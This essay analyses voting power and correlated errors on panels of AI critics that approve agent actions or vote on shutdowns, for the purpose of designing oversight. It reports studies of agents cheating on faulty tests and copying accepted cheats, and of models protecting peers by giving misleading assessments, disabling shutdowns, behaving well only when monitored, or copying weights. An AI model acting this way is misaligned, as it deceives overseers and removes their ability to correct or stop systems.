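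For single yes-or-no votes, an earlier theorem by Kahn, Kalai and Linial gives the smaller bound of n/log n, and for balanced rules that bound applies to either outcome. Longer messages matter because they allow very lopsided rules. In an example from Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani, each member sends a number from 0 to n − 1, and the proposal passes only if nobody sends 0. Any member can defeat the proposal alone, but no small coalition can reliably make it pass, because each outsider may still send a 0.

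We can conclude little about a panel of nine from these results, because they hold only up to an unspecified constant and the logarithm grows slowly. Even for a million members, √(log₂ n) is only about 4.5. Simple majority is far easier to capture than the theorem requires. On a panel of 101 members with a quota of 51, a cluster of 17 members, or 17% of the seats, has a group power of about 0.94. The cluster on the nine-seat panel needs 44% of the seats for the same power.

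### What replacing the cluster would change

An operator who is thinking of replacing the four systems has a different question again, and the answer depends on what takes their place. Suppose all four always vote yes. The table shows how often proposals pass as the operator either changes the copies' votes to no, one at a time, or replaces the copies with independent critics that vote by fair coin flip:

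| Copies changed or replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes changed to no | 96.9% | 81.3% | 50.0% | 18.8% | 3.1% |
| Copies replaced with independent critics | 96.9% | 89.1% | 77.3% | 63.7% | 50.0% |

Changing the first copy's vote lowers the passage rate by 15.6 points, which is one member's causal influence when shared training explains the agreement. Changing all four votes lowers the rate by 93.8 points, not the 62.5 that four times the first drop would give, because the second and third changes each lower it by twice as much as the first. The second change splits the copies two against two, which leaves the decision to the outsiders' majority, and the third ends that split.

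The causal measure of Bovens and Beisbart suits a fault that affects a single copy but not the shared model. To find the effect of replacing the model, the operator should change all four votes together. Replacing one copy would lower passage by eight points, and replacing the other three would lower it by another 39. An operator who tested only the first replacement could easily conclude that the rest weren't worth the trouble.

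Passage rates can also hide the effect of a replacement. If the four copies always agree but are equally likely to say yes or no, half of all proposals pass both before and after independent critics replace them. Yet 46.9% of individual decisions change, because the old cluster and its replacements produce different outcomes, on average, in half the cases that the outsiders leave open. The share is the same if the cluster always says yes, but every change is then from pass to fail instead of in either direction.

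### Outsiders who usually say yes

All these results assume that the outsiders flip fair coins. If each instead approves 80% of proposals, still independently, the probability that they leave the outcome open is

1 − 0.8⁵ − 0.2⁵ = 0.672.

This is the cluster's group power in Marichal and Mathonet's weighted version, which gives each combination of outsiders' votes its actual probability. It is lower than 0.9375 mainly because the outsiders now pass a third of proposals without any help. The other measures for a perfectly cohesive cluster change too:

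| | Outsiders approve 50% | Outsiders approve 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the cluster as a group | 0.9375 | 0.672 |
| Cluster's influence, Zwillinger, L = 1/2 | 0.469 | 0.336 |
| Cluster member's chance of being decisive, L = 1/2 | 0.156 | 0.208 |
| Outsider's chance of being decisive, L = 1/2 | 0.0625 | 0.206 |
| The same, if the cluster always says yes | 0.0625 | 0.002 |
| The same, if the cluster always says no | 0.0625 | 0.410 |

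An outsider's chance of being decisive now depends heavily on which way the cluster votes. If the cluster always votes no, a proposal needs all five outsiders, so each outsider is decisive when the other four vote yes, which happens often. If the cluster always votes yes, an outsider is decisive only when the other four all vote no, which almost never happens.

With fair coins, an outsider's chance of being decisive fell from 0.273 to 0.0625 as the cluster became more cohesive. It instead rises slightly, from 0.192 at p = 0.5 to 0.206 at p = 1, when outsiders approve 80% of the time and the cluster is equally likely to approve or reject. Whether a cluster takes power from outsiders therefore depends on how often they approve as well as on the rule.

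The gap between the effects of changing one vote and changing all four also widens. If the cluster always votes yes, switching its votes to no, one at a time, lowers the passage rate from almost 100% to 99.3%, 94.2%, 73.7% and finally 32.8%. An operator who tested only one vote would see a drop of 0.6 points and might decide that the cluster hardly mattered, although switching all four lowers the rate by 67 points.

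Replacing an always-yes cluster with four independent critics that approve 80% of proposals would lower passage by only about two points, to 98.0%. Replacing an always-no cluster with the same critics would raise it by 65. The two clusters are equally predictable and have the same group power, so neither Zwillinger's zero nor Beisbart's 0.672 would tell the operator which replacement matters more. (Two points may still be important if the proposals in question are the dangerous ones.)

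The outsiders' independence matters as much as their approval rate. Suppose each outsider again votes yes half the time, but their votes have a correlation of 1/3, as in Straffin's homogeneity model. Every number of yes votes from zero to five is then equally likely, and the cluster's group power falls from 0.9375 to 4/6, or 0.67. If the five outsiders always agree, they meet the quota by themselves and the cluster has no power.

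## Why the votes of AI systems are not independent

The calculations for the nine-seat panel assumed that the five outsiders were unrelated, but real AI systems seldom are. They may have learned from similar text, face the same difficult cases, read each other's work or be copies of one model, and any of these can produce the same voting record. Bovens and Beisbart's causal measure and the operator's choice of remedy both depend on which cause is responsible.

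### Similar training

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models from different companies make different mistakes. They took hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions that both had missed, and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option:

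| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong option when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |

Even unrelated models would exceed the random baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The differences between pairs are more informative. On Helm, two models from the same company shared wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average did so about 14 points more often. On Hugging Face, a shared company added 7 points and a shared base architecture added 8, while the same difference in accuracy added only 5.

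Models from different companies can also have a common origin that isn't publicly known. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

To see what such similarity does to decisions, they simulated employers who each chose a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. An applicant needed only one yes from 20 employers, yet about 20% got no interview at all. Independent rankings would have left out 0.3%. (Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so the gap isn't all shared error.)

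The percentages in the table can't stand in for correlations on an oversight panel, where two critics who are both wrong always agree and the question is how often they are wrong together. The similarity measure of Goel and colleagues, which they call CAPA, is closer to what an operator needs:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the level two models of the same accuracy would reach if their errors were independent. Observed agreement reflects the probability each model assigns to every option, as well as its final choice. For two equally accurate judges who give plain yes-or-no answers, CAPA equals the error correlation φ.

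Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' result on accuracy. They also had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether free-text answers from 39 models were correct. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for those models' accuracy (partial correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65). Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. So an operator should also ask how closely the critics resemble the agent they review, because critics that share the agent's blind spots will tend to approve its mistakes together.

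The models in those two studies are now old. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, published in October 2026, covers newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. As described earlier, its models usually shared their wrong answers. It also reports that models cluster by ability more than by company, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The clusters are based on raw agreement, which makes this finding weaker than it looks. Given the three models' accuracies, Opus would agree with Gemini on about 79% of questions and with Sonnet on about 71% even if their errors were independent.

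Li and Hai tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are among the newest models with published error correlations. They assumed that each vote depends on whether a hidden score is above or below a cutoff, and estimated the correlation between these scores. Their figures are therefore higher than φ, the correlation between the errors themselves. If critics are right 80% of the time, a score correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a φ of about 0.37. Open models from different families had an average score correlation of about 0.6. For eight leading commercial models, all from different companies, the average was 0.76 when they used reasoning to judge false answers to trick questions. No comparable figures seem to exist yet for the flagship models released since the summer of 2026.

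### Whether mixing model families helps

The obvious remedy for similar training is to choose models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this on 15 open models from five families. They measured how often two models both accept the same false claim, using simple classifiers called probes to read each model's judgment from its internal activations. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation φ, both accept a false claim with probability

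p₁p₂ + φ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Pairs of AI systems from different families had an average error correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But they accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, hardly less than the 9.8% for same-family pairs. With a second type of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

The formula shows why the gain is so small. If two critics each accept 20% of bad proposals and their errors are independent, both will accept the same bad proposal 4% of the time. At a correlation of 0.36 this joint rate is 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 only reduces it to 8.2%. With critics who each accept 10% of bad proposals, the joint rate would be 4.2% even at a correlation of 0.36. An operator who must choose between a more accurate critic and a less correlated one should usually take the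 more accurate one.

Model family may also be the wrong basis for judging independence. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by compressing their answers to 100 open-ended prompts. Two models' answers compress to a smaller file together if the models produce text in similar ways. After adjusting for length, meaning and ability, models that were further apart on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmark families tested, though the relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22. Five-model panels chosen with the measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other panels of similar ability. The method needs no answer key, so an operator could use it before a panel has any record.

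### Cases that are hard for everyone

AI systems with no common training can still fail on the same cases. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of a popular idea in software engineering, that several teams should write the same program separately and let the programs vote. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defense problem, all from one specification. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million inputs. The worst version failed on fewer than 1% of them, but two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. A later analysis of the faults found that some programs had made logically unrelated mistakes but still failed on the same inputs, because those inputs were harder to handle correctly.

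Such critics can be independent on every single case and still be correlated over many cases. Let d be the probability that a critic errs on a particular case, and suppose it is the same for every critic. If they err independently once the case is fixed, two critics both err on it with probability d². Averaged over all cases, d² is larger than the square of the average d, and the difference is the variance of d. Therefore

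error correlation = variance of d / [e(1 − e)],

where e is the average error rate. Take the earlier panel whose judges were right 95% of the time on half the cases and 65% on the other half. The variance of d is 0.0225 and e is 0.2, so the correlation is 0.14. Yet for anyone who knows which kind of case is on the table, one judge's error says nothing about another's.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how the errors of copies of the same model correlate, both on a single question and across questions. They gave 15 open models 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up, and collected 2.5 million answers. On any one question, two copies' deviations from the model's average error were practically uncorrelated. Across questions, the correlation between their errors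 was typically 0.906, because all copies were too high on some questions and too low on others. Averaging thirty copies reduced the error by only 1.7%. If each model's errors had cancelled out on every question, the reduction would have been between 74 and 79%.

Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59. Very roughly, 59% of the variation in error is shared across models, 31% is specific to each model, and about 9% is random variation between copies of the same model. Adding copies of a model to a panel averages out only the random variation.

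Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that these correlations don't identify their cause. The models may have learned the same misconception from similar text, the question may be misleading, or the answer key may be wrong. Faulty answer keys were not the main source in their data, but they can be in other data. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven exam questions on which at least 36 of 37 models had chosen the same wrong option. Six of the seven had either a mistaken key or more than one right answer. An operator who finds that a whole panel has given the same wrong answer should therefore check the key first.

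The hardest questions in the Colombian study were hard for several other reasons. Some referred to a document the models did not have, and another depended on a court ruling that came after their training data. An oversight panel could have a similar problem if the operator leaves out the log file that shows what an agent did. All the critics would then miss the problem, however different they were, and the operator would have to supply the file because replacing the critics would not help.

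How hard a case is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for models. Adjusting for how much people disagreed about each item removed only about 7% of the shortfall of Kohli's panel. A better test is to give the cases on which the models fail together to a very different reviewer, such as a human expert or a program that runs the code. If that reviewer does well, the models are failing because of something they have in common.

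### Contact between agents

Agents that can read each other's work may also influence each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one visible test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. Agents could act honestly, by submitting correct code or reporting the fault, or cheat by breaking the rule to pass. In the team conditions, each agent could also open a record of its teammates' submissions.

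Of the agents who saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This difference alone doesn't prove that the agents influenced each other. Some problems may tempt every agent to cheat, so cheating would be concentrated in the same teams even if nobody read the record. For the same reason, matching votes in a panel's log don't by themselves prove that its members influenced each other.

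Vaid therefore planted records with different contents and gave them to agents with the same model, problems and instructions. Whether an agent saw a cheat now depended on the experimenter, and no longer on how tempting the problem was. Any systematic difference in cheating must then be an effect of the record. This is the experiment that Bovens and Beisbart had proposed for judges, with a teammate's submission in place of a vote. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated:

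| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Seeing one accepted cheat raised cheating by 41 to 77 percentage points in the models it affected. Claude Opus 5.5 was unaffected and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. Agents that can read each other's work therefore don't always copy it, so an operator has to test the particular models on the panel.

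The 44% in the first row has a different cause. In an earlier experiment, a third of the agents had cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone who received the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and did not receive it. The agents who cheated in that first round had read the same instruction and had not copied anyone, so hiding their work from each other would not have stopped them.

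Rejecting a bad submission didn't stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. Early warnings worked better. When six teammates' submissions included one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. A warning from one honest teammate in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. On a panel whose critics vote in turn, an early objection might similarly have much more influence than a late one, although the Banzhaf measure gives every seat the same power.

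The sizes of these effects may not carry over to critics, because copying code is different from copying a verdict. The Fermi experiment, in which teams of copies could read one another's estimates and revise them, provides better evidence about judgments. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of estimates within a team by 93% but barely changed the error that the copies shared. In a second set of runs, agents that revised without seeing other agents' answers improved at least as much. Discussion can therefore make a panel far more unanimous while hardly improving its accuracy.

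### Copies of one model

Copies share all of their training, so an operator who wants them to disagree has to vary something else. The easiest option is to let each copy sample its answer at random, but this has very little effect. When Li and Hai sampled the same model repeatedly, the median score correlation was 1.00, and a majority vote of three samples was barely better than a single sample. Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random, and changed their teams' error by about 1% at most.

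Letting the copies reason before they vote may do more to reduce the correlation between their votes. In Li and Hai's test of five models on fact-checking, the score correlation between copies fell from 1.00 to 0.80 with reasoning, though the uncertainty is large (0.60 to 0.98). Different models that reasoned about the same kind of claim had a correlation of only 0.38.

Another way to try to make judges' errors less alike is to give them different prompts. In the study by Scarinci and colleagues, which varied both prompts and models, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. By the formula for effective votes, three judges from one family would be worth 1.5 independent votes, and three from different families 1.8. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes a stronger version for competition mathematics, in which each copy followed its own strategy, such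 as working backwards or trying small cases first, but the approach failed.

Operators can also assign roles, for example by telling one copy to act as a security expert and another as a lawyer. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) found that changing a model's role changes which questions it answers correctly. But roles can also add errors. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that expert roles lowered accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam from 71.6% to 68.0%. If two copies without roles have an error correlation of 0.80, roles that lower accuracy by this much would have to reduce the correlation to 0.65 to keep the copies from being wrong together more often than before.

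Giving the copies different evidence looks more promising than giving them different instructions. Different evidence worked for the city council classifiers in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, although that study did not compare it with different instructions.

### What a leader-and-followers model can represent

Zwillinger's team model, in which each member follows the leader with the same probability p, best fits copies of one AI model. The leader's wish corresponds to the copies' usual verdict, which somebody can change.

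A single leader is a fair approximation for different models too. Li and Hai found that one common factor reproduced most of the correlations among their 28 models, with an average error of 0.11 on correlations that averaged 0.55 in magnitude. But the members of a real panel follow such a factor to different degrees. When Li and Hai gave every pair in a committee the same correlation, their predictions of the committee's losses improved only about half as much as when they used each pair's actual correlation.

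Zwillinger's model can also represent a shared bias, using a leader who always wants yes. When Gorbett and colleagues used AI models' direct yes-or-no answers, pairs accepted the same false claim 30% of the time. Correcting for the AI models' general tendency to say yes lowered the figure to 13%. Such a tendency adds no correlation in Zwillinger's model, so an operator who fitted the team to correlations alone would miss it.

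Hard cases cause more trouble, because p then varies from case to case. Consider two nine-seat panels on which yes and no are equally likely. On one, every member follows the leader 90% of the time. On the other, members always follow on 64% of cases, the clear ones, and toss coins on the rest:

| | p is always 0.9 | p is 1 or 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two votes | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Unanimous votes | 39% | 64% |
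| Chance that a member is decisive | 0.005 | 0.098 |

The two panels have identical pairwise correlations, but members of the second are decisive about twenty times as often. An operator who fits a single p to a panel with both clear and difficult cases will therefore underestimate how often one vote matters. The mistake is easy to spot because the fitted model also predicts too few unanimous votes.

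A single p is also limiting if members stick together more on bad proposals than on good ones. Li and Hai give an example with nine critics who each approve 75% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones. If their errors are more correlated on bad proposals, nine approvals can be weaker evidence that a proposal is good than eight approvals and one rejection. This can't happen in Zwillinger's model if p is the same for good and bad proposals.

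If the members share only the difficulty of the cases, the leader is also a fiction. One can still calculate the influence of the leader's wish, but no developer or prompt writer could change that wish, so the number doesn't measure anyone's power.

The model is least suited to agents that communicate with each other. Its followers respond only to the leader, whereas Vaid's agents copied one teammate and then mostly stopped copying when two others objected. If critics vote in turn and tend to copy the first vote, a team with the first critic as leader may fit the voting record very well, but the fitted p holds only while critics can see earlier votes.

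## Approval votes, shutdown votes and the direction of influence

On a nine-seat panel with simple majority rule, a proposal needs five votes to pass, and five votes against defeat it. If the quota is raised to seven, three votes against are enough, so a cluster of four similar AI systems voting together can defeat any proposal. This is reassuring when the panel is voting on whether to let an agent act, but worrying when it is voting on whether to shut a system down, because the cluster can block the shutdown.

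### Power to prevent and power to initiate

The Banzhaf measure gives one figure for a voter's ability to turn a result in either direction. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, treated the two directions separately. A voter's power to prevent action is the share of passing votes that the voter could have stopped by switching to no. Their power to initiate action is the share of failing votes that they could have passed by switching to yes. If W of the 2ⁿ possible coalitions win, and η of those would lose without the voter, then

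power to prevent = η / W
power to initiate = η / (2ⁿ − W).

When half of all coalitions win, both of Coleman's measures equal the Banzhaf measure. For this reason, *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012* (2018) uses them only for the election of the Greek president, which had a quota of 60%.

Suppose yes means "shut down", four of the nine seats vote as a bloc, and the other five members vote by independent coin flip:

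| Votes needed to shut down | Bloc's Banzhaf measure | Bloc's share of the Banzhaf index | Power to prevent a shutdown | Power to initiate a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 35% | 0.33 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 57% | 0.68 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 75% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 57% | 1 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 35% | 1 | 0.33 |

At a quota of seven, a shutdown needs yes votes from the bloc and at least three outsiders, which happens in 16 of the 64 combinations of votes. The bloc could stop all 16 by switching to no. By switching to yes, it could pass 16 of the 48 combinations that fail, because at least three outsiders already vote yes in those 16.

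Raising the quota from five to seven cuts the bloc's share of the index from 75% to 35%, less than its 44% of the seats. It also gives the bloc an absolute veto over shutdowns, so someone who looked only at the index would wrongly conclude that the higher quota had weakened the bloc.

The Banzhaf figures for quotas of three and seven are identical because swapping the meanings of yes and no turns one rule into the other and leaves every Banzhaf measure unchanged. Requiring seven of nine votes to shut a system down is the same as letting any three members keep it running. The Banzhaf measure is the harmonic mean of Coleman's two measures, so it can't show which of them is larger.

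Coleman's measures give the same comparison between voters under one rule as the Banzhaf measure, because each divides every voter's count by the same number. Napel describes them as inessential rescalings of the Banzhaf measure, but the rescaling matters for comparing rules and for deciding whether a voter is better placed to block or to pass.

The UN Security Council is an extreme case. Coleman found that its original rules nearly immobilized it and that enlarging it weakened it further. If every member votes by coin flip and none abstains, 2.8% of proposals pass under the original rule, which required seven votes of eleven, including those of all five permanent members. Under the present rule, 2.6% pass. Each permanent member can block every resolution, but by switching its vote it could have passed fewer than 3% of those that fail.

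### What happens when the vote fails

A high quota favors whatever happens when a vote fails. If an approval vote fails, the agent doesn't act, so a high quota protects against wrong approvals but delays some good actions. If a shutdown vote fails, the system keeps running, so a high quota protects against needless shutdowns but makes necessary ones harder.

If the two GPT-5 critics that review simulation scripts must both approve a script, either can stop a bad one. But if halting a running job required both to agree, either could keep a bad job going.

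A cluster with m of n seats can block any proposal if the quota is above n − m, and can pass any proposal alone if the quota is m or less. A cluster with four of nine seats can therefore block at a quota of six or more and pass proposals alone at four or less, so five is the only quota that gives it neither power.

### The best quota when errors are correlated

That choice depends on the costs of the two kinds of mistake and on how often members make each mistake together. Li and Hai combine these in one model. A proposal is either good or bad, and the panel passes it if at least k of its n members say yes. The expected loss, up to scale, is

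chance of rejecting a good proposal + κ × chance of passing a bad one,

where κ is the ratio of bad to good proposals multiplied by the cost of a wrong yes relative to a wrong no. Raising the quota from k to k + 1 changes the result only when exactly k members say yes. It therefore pays if exactly k yes votes are less than κ times as likely on a good proposal as on a bad one.

In this model, the hidden score behind each member's vote is

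Z = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × ε,

where W is a random factor that all members share and ε is the member's own. The correlation ρ may differ between good and bad proposals, so members can be more prone to pass a bad proposal together than to reject a good one together.

A simpler calculation with the beta-binomial model shows how much this can matter. Suppose nine members each say yes to 75% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones, and the two kinds are equally common. For an approval vote, let a wrong yes cost ten times as much as a wrong no (κ = 10). For a shutdown vote, in which a good proposal is a necessary shutdown, let a wrong no cost ten times as much as a wrong yes (κ = 0.1). The best quotas are:

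| Correlation on good proposals | Correlation on bad proposals | Best quota for approvals | Best quota for shutdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 8 | 2 |

Correlation on bad proposals calls for a higher approval quota, because members may wrongly vote yes together. Correlation on necessary shutdowns calls for a lower shutdown quota, because members may wrongly vote no together. If the correlation is 0.2 on both good and bad proposals, an approval panel that keeps the quota of six does worse than one that rejects everything.

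These quotas also depend on how often a shutdown is necessary. If only one shutdown vote in a hundred concerned a system that should be stopped, κ would rise to 9.9 and the best quota for independent members would be six, as for approvals. A missed shutdown would have to be about 300 times as harmful as a needless one to bring the quota back to four. An operator therefore has to estimate how often people will call for a shutdown without good reason.

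Li and Hai tested their model on 174,384 votes, which came from 28 AI models voting four times on each of 1,557 items. Half of the items, or slightly fewer, were bad. These included solutions with a planted arithmetic error and programs altered so that they failed a test. Li and Hai estimated approval rates and correlations from the odd-numbered items, then predicted committees' losses on the even-numbered ones. The predictions accounted for 97% of the variation in loss when they included correlations, and 84% when they treated members as independent.

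An extra yes vote can weaken the evidence that a proposal is good when ρ differs between good and bad proposals, as in the earlier example of nine approvals. This happened in 38 of the 162 settings that Li and Hai checked numerically, so they recommend calculating the loss for every possible quota.

The evidence that correlation differs between good and bad items is weaker than the evidence that correlation matters. For open models from different families, the average score correlation was 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones, although the gap was larger for individual pairs. The improvement in losses described earlier came from modeling correlation at all, not specifically from letting it differ. Li and Hai tested only values of κ between 1/4 and 4, and in a decision to shut down a dangerous system, the losses from the two kinds of error could be far more unequal.

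### Who may overrule whom

A quota gives every member the same kind of authority on every case. A panel could instead let one member overrule another only on specified grounds. Ali (2026) tested this in *Who May Overrule the Agent?* with two AI systems, one that made a decision and another that reviewed it. From seven policies, the decision-maker had to pick the one that served everyone best among those that respected a limit protecting one group.

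Ali compared two rules for when a reviewer's recommendation becomes the decision. Under broad override, it always did, so in voting terms the reviewer was a dictator. Under an evidence gate, it did only if the reviewer showed, with figures a program could check, that the original choice broke the limit and the replacement did not. Ali applied both rules to the same reviews, so any difference in outcomes came from the reviewer's authority, not its competence.

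With broad override, both models tested, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, replaced 85 of 96 correct decisions with worse ones. The gate prevented all of these changes and was just as good at turning violations into the best decision. However, it also prevented reviewers from improving decisions that were permissible but not the best. This hardly mattered in the policy tasks, where broad override found the best policy in only two such cases with Qwen and six with Mistral. In a second set of tasks, about choosing public projects, broad override found the best option in 51% of such cases with Qwen and 87.5% with Mistral.

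Ali then gave reviewers an explicit choice to keep the decision, replace it or escalate. Qwen now kept all 48 correct decisions but also let 19 of 48 violations stand, while Mistral replaced all 48 correct decisions. Giving reviewers the option to keep a decision was therefore no substitute for limiting their authority.

An evidence gate might suit shutdowns. A critic with checkable proof that an agent had broken a rule could stop the agent alone and at once, while shutdowns on vaguer grounds would go to a vote. A cluster of four couldn't veto a shutdown based on proof, even if the quota for the vote were seven. Ali suggested a similar mixture of unilateral authority and voting but did not test it. The experiments used small models and tables of seven options with known best answers. A program also can't check every reason for stopping a system.

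### From routine cases to a rare vote

An operator can measure correlations between members' votes on hundreds of routine approvals, but a panel may vote on shutting down an AI system once a year or never. The routine figures are useful for a shutdown vote only if members judge it in the same way as they judge routine approvals.

The effect of adding members can differ even between ordinary tasks. When Li and Hai enlarged committees from three members to 25, the average loss fell on fact-checking, code review and trick questions but rose on mathematics. Their test of the model used new items from the same four collections, so it doesn't show that correlations measured on one kind of decision predict votes on another.

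A change of behavior on rare votes would also barely affect the overall correlation. Suppose four systems approve half of all routine proposals, with a correlation of 0.10 between their votes. One case in a hundred is a shutdown vote, and all four always vote no in those cases. Including them raises the measured correlation only to 0.11. Correlation can't be calculated from the shutdown votes alone, because it is undefined when a member's vote never varies. Li and Hai had to leave out pairs in which a model approved or rejected nearly everything.

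The operator should therefore separately measure how often each member votes for a shutdown that is known to be necessary. This requires staged cases, which the members may recognize as tests.

### Evidence that AI systems protect one another

Votes on another AI system's fate may be unusual. Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues tested eight models in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. They gave each model a routine task, such as grading another AI agent's work or managing the files on a server. Doing the task faithfully would lead to the other agent's shutdown or the deletion of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. The researchers did not tell the model to protect the other agent. They told it only about the two agents' past dealings, which they varied from cooperative to hostile.

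All eight models sometimes protected the other agent. Depending on the task, they gave misleading assessments, disabled the shutdown, complied only when they expected monitoring, or copied the other agent's weights elsewhere. Protection rates reached 99% for cooperative partners, and models sometimes protected even partners they recognized as uncooperative. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted partner in 99.7% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused the task openly and argued that its partner deserved an appeal.

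Such high rates are not typical of every model and setting. *Peer preservation in LLMs* describes a replication with five of the eight models. The replication found effects in the same direction in most scenarios, with more protection for better partners, but its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash in their own unchanged setup. More reasoning increased the behavior in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

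According to *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For*, some critics suspect that the design of the scenarios produced the results, or that the models recognized a simulation. Potter replied that the team had never claimed the models were genuinely motivated to protect peers. Google DeepMind had found that models rarely schemed to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goal, but Song told Kahn that the peer experiments contained no such language. Song also said that the team didn't know what caused the behavior. Possible explanations include role-playing, patterns in the training data and an overly broad idea of harm.

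The replication makes loyalty among AI systems a less likely explanation. When a human employee who would lose their job replaced the AI agent, four models protected the human about as much. The models may be reluctant to give a verdict that harms anyone, which could affect a shutdown panel in the same way as loyalty. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, reports the researchers' warning that AI agents might be reluctant to recommend shutdowns or flag failures.

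All these experiments gave tasks to single models, and none counted the votes of a panel, so a shared tendency to vote against shutdown is an inference. A model that protects another agent while working alone might not vote to keep it running, and even if panel members did vote this way, they might not do so on the same cases.

The lean may also differ between models. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* tested four older models in shutdown decisions and found three patterns: overriding the decision, refusing to take part and complying fully. A mixed panel might therefore split, while copies of one model would probably lean the same way. The lean could be stronger if the system facing shutdown came from the same model family. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for the welfare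 of models from their own family than for that of other models.

A voting lean measured in one generation of models may not last into the next. Fiora Starlight (2026), writing for a research lab that objects to how companies retire their models, reports in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* that newer models are much less averse to their own retirement than older ones. Replacing the models on a panel could change how it votes on shutdowns even if votes on routine matters stayed just as correlated.

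### What a common lean would do

The possible damage is large enough to plan for. Suppose each member of the nine-seat panel judges a shutdown correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. The middle column shows what happens if four of them instead always vote no:

| Votes needed to shut down | Necessary shutdown passes, no lean | Necessary shutdown passes, four always vote no | Needless shutdown passes, no lean |
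|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | >99.9% | 99.1% | 5.3% |
| 4 | >99.9% | 91.9% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 59.0% | 0.09% |
| 7 | 94.7% | 0% | <0.001% |

With a quota of seven, the cluster's lean against shutdown makes a shutdown impossible, although the panel would have looked reliable in any test on routine cases. A quota of four would limit the harm, but it would also let the cluster shut the system down without any other votes. If the four were perfect copies that wrongly voted for shutdown in 10% of the cases where none was needed, the panel would shut the system down in at least 10% of those cases.

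Counting the copies as one vote avoids this trade-off. The panel then has six votes. Suppose a shutdown needs three. If the copies always vote no, a necessary shutdown still passes 99.1% of the time. If they have no lean but make their mistakes together, a needless shutdown passes 1.6% of the time. Both figures depend on the five outsiders judging independently and not sharing the lean.
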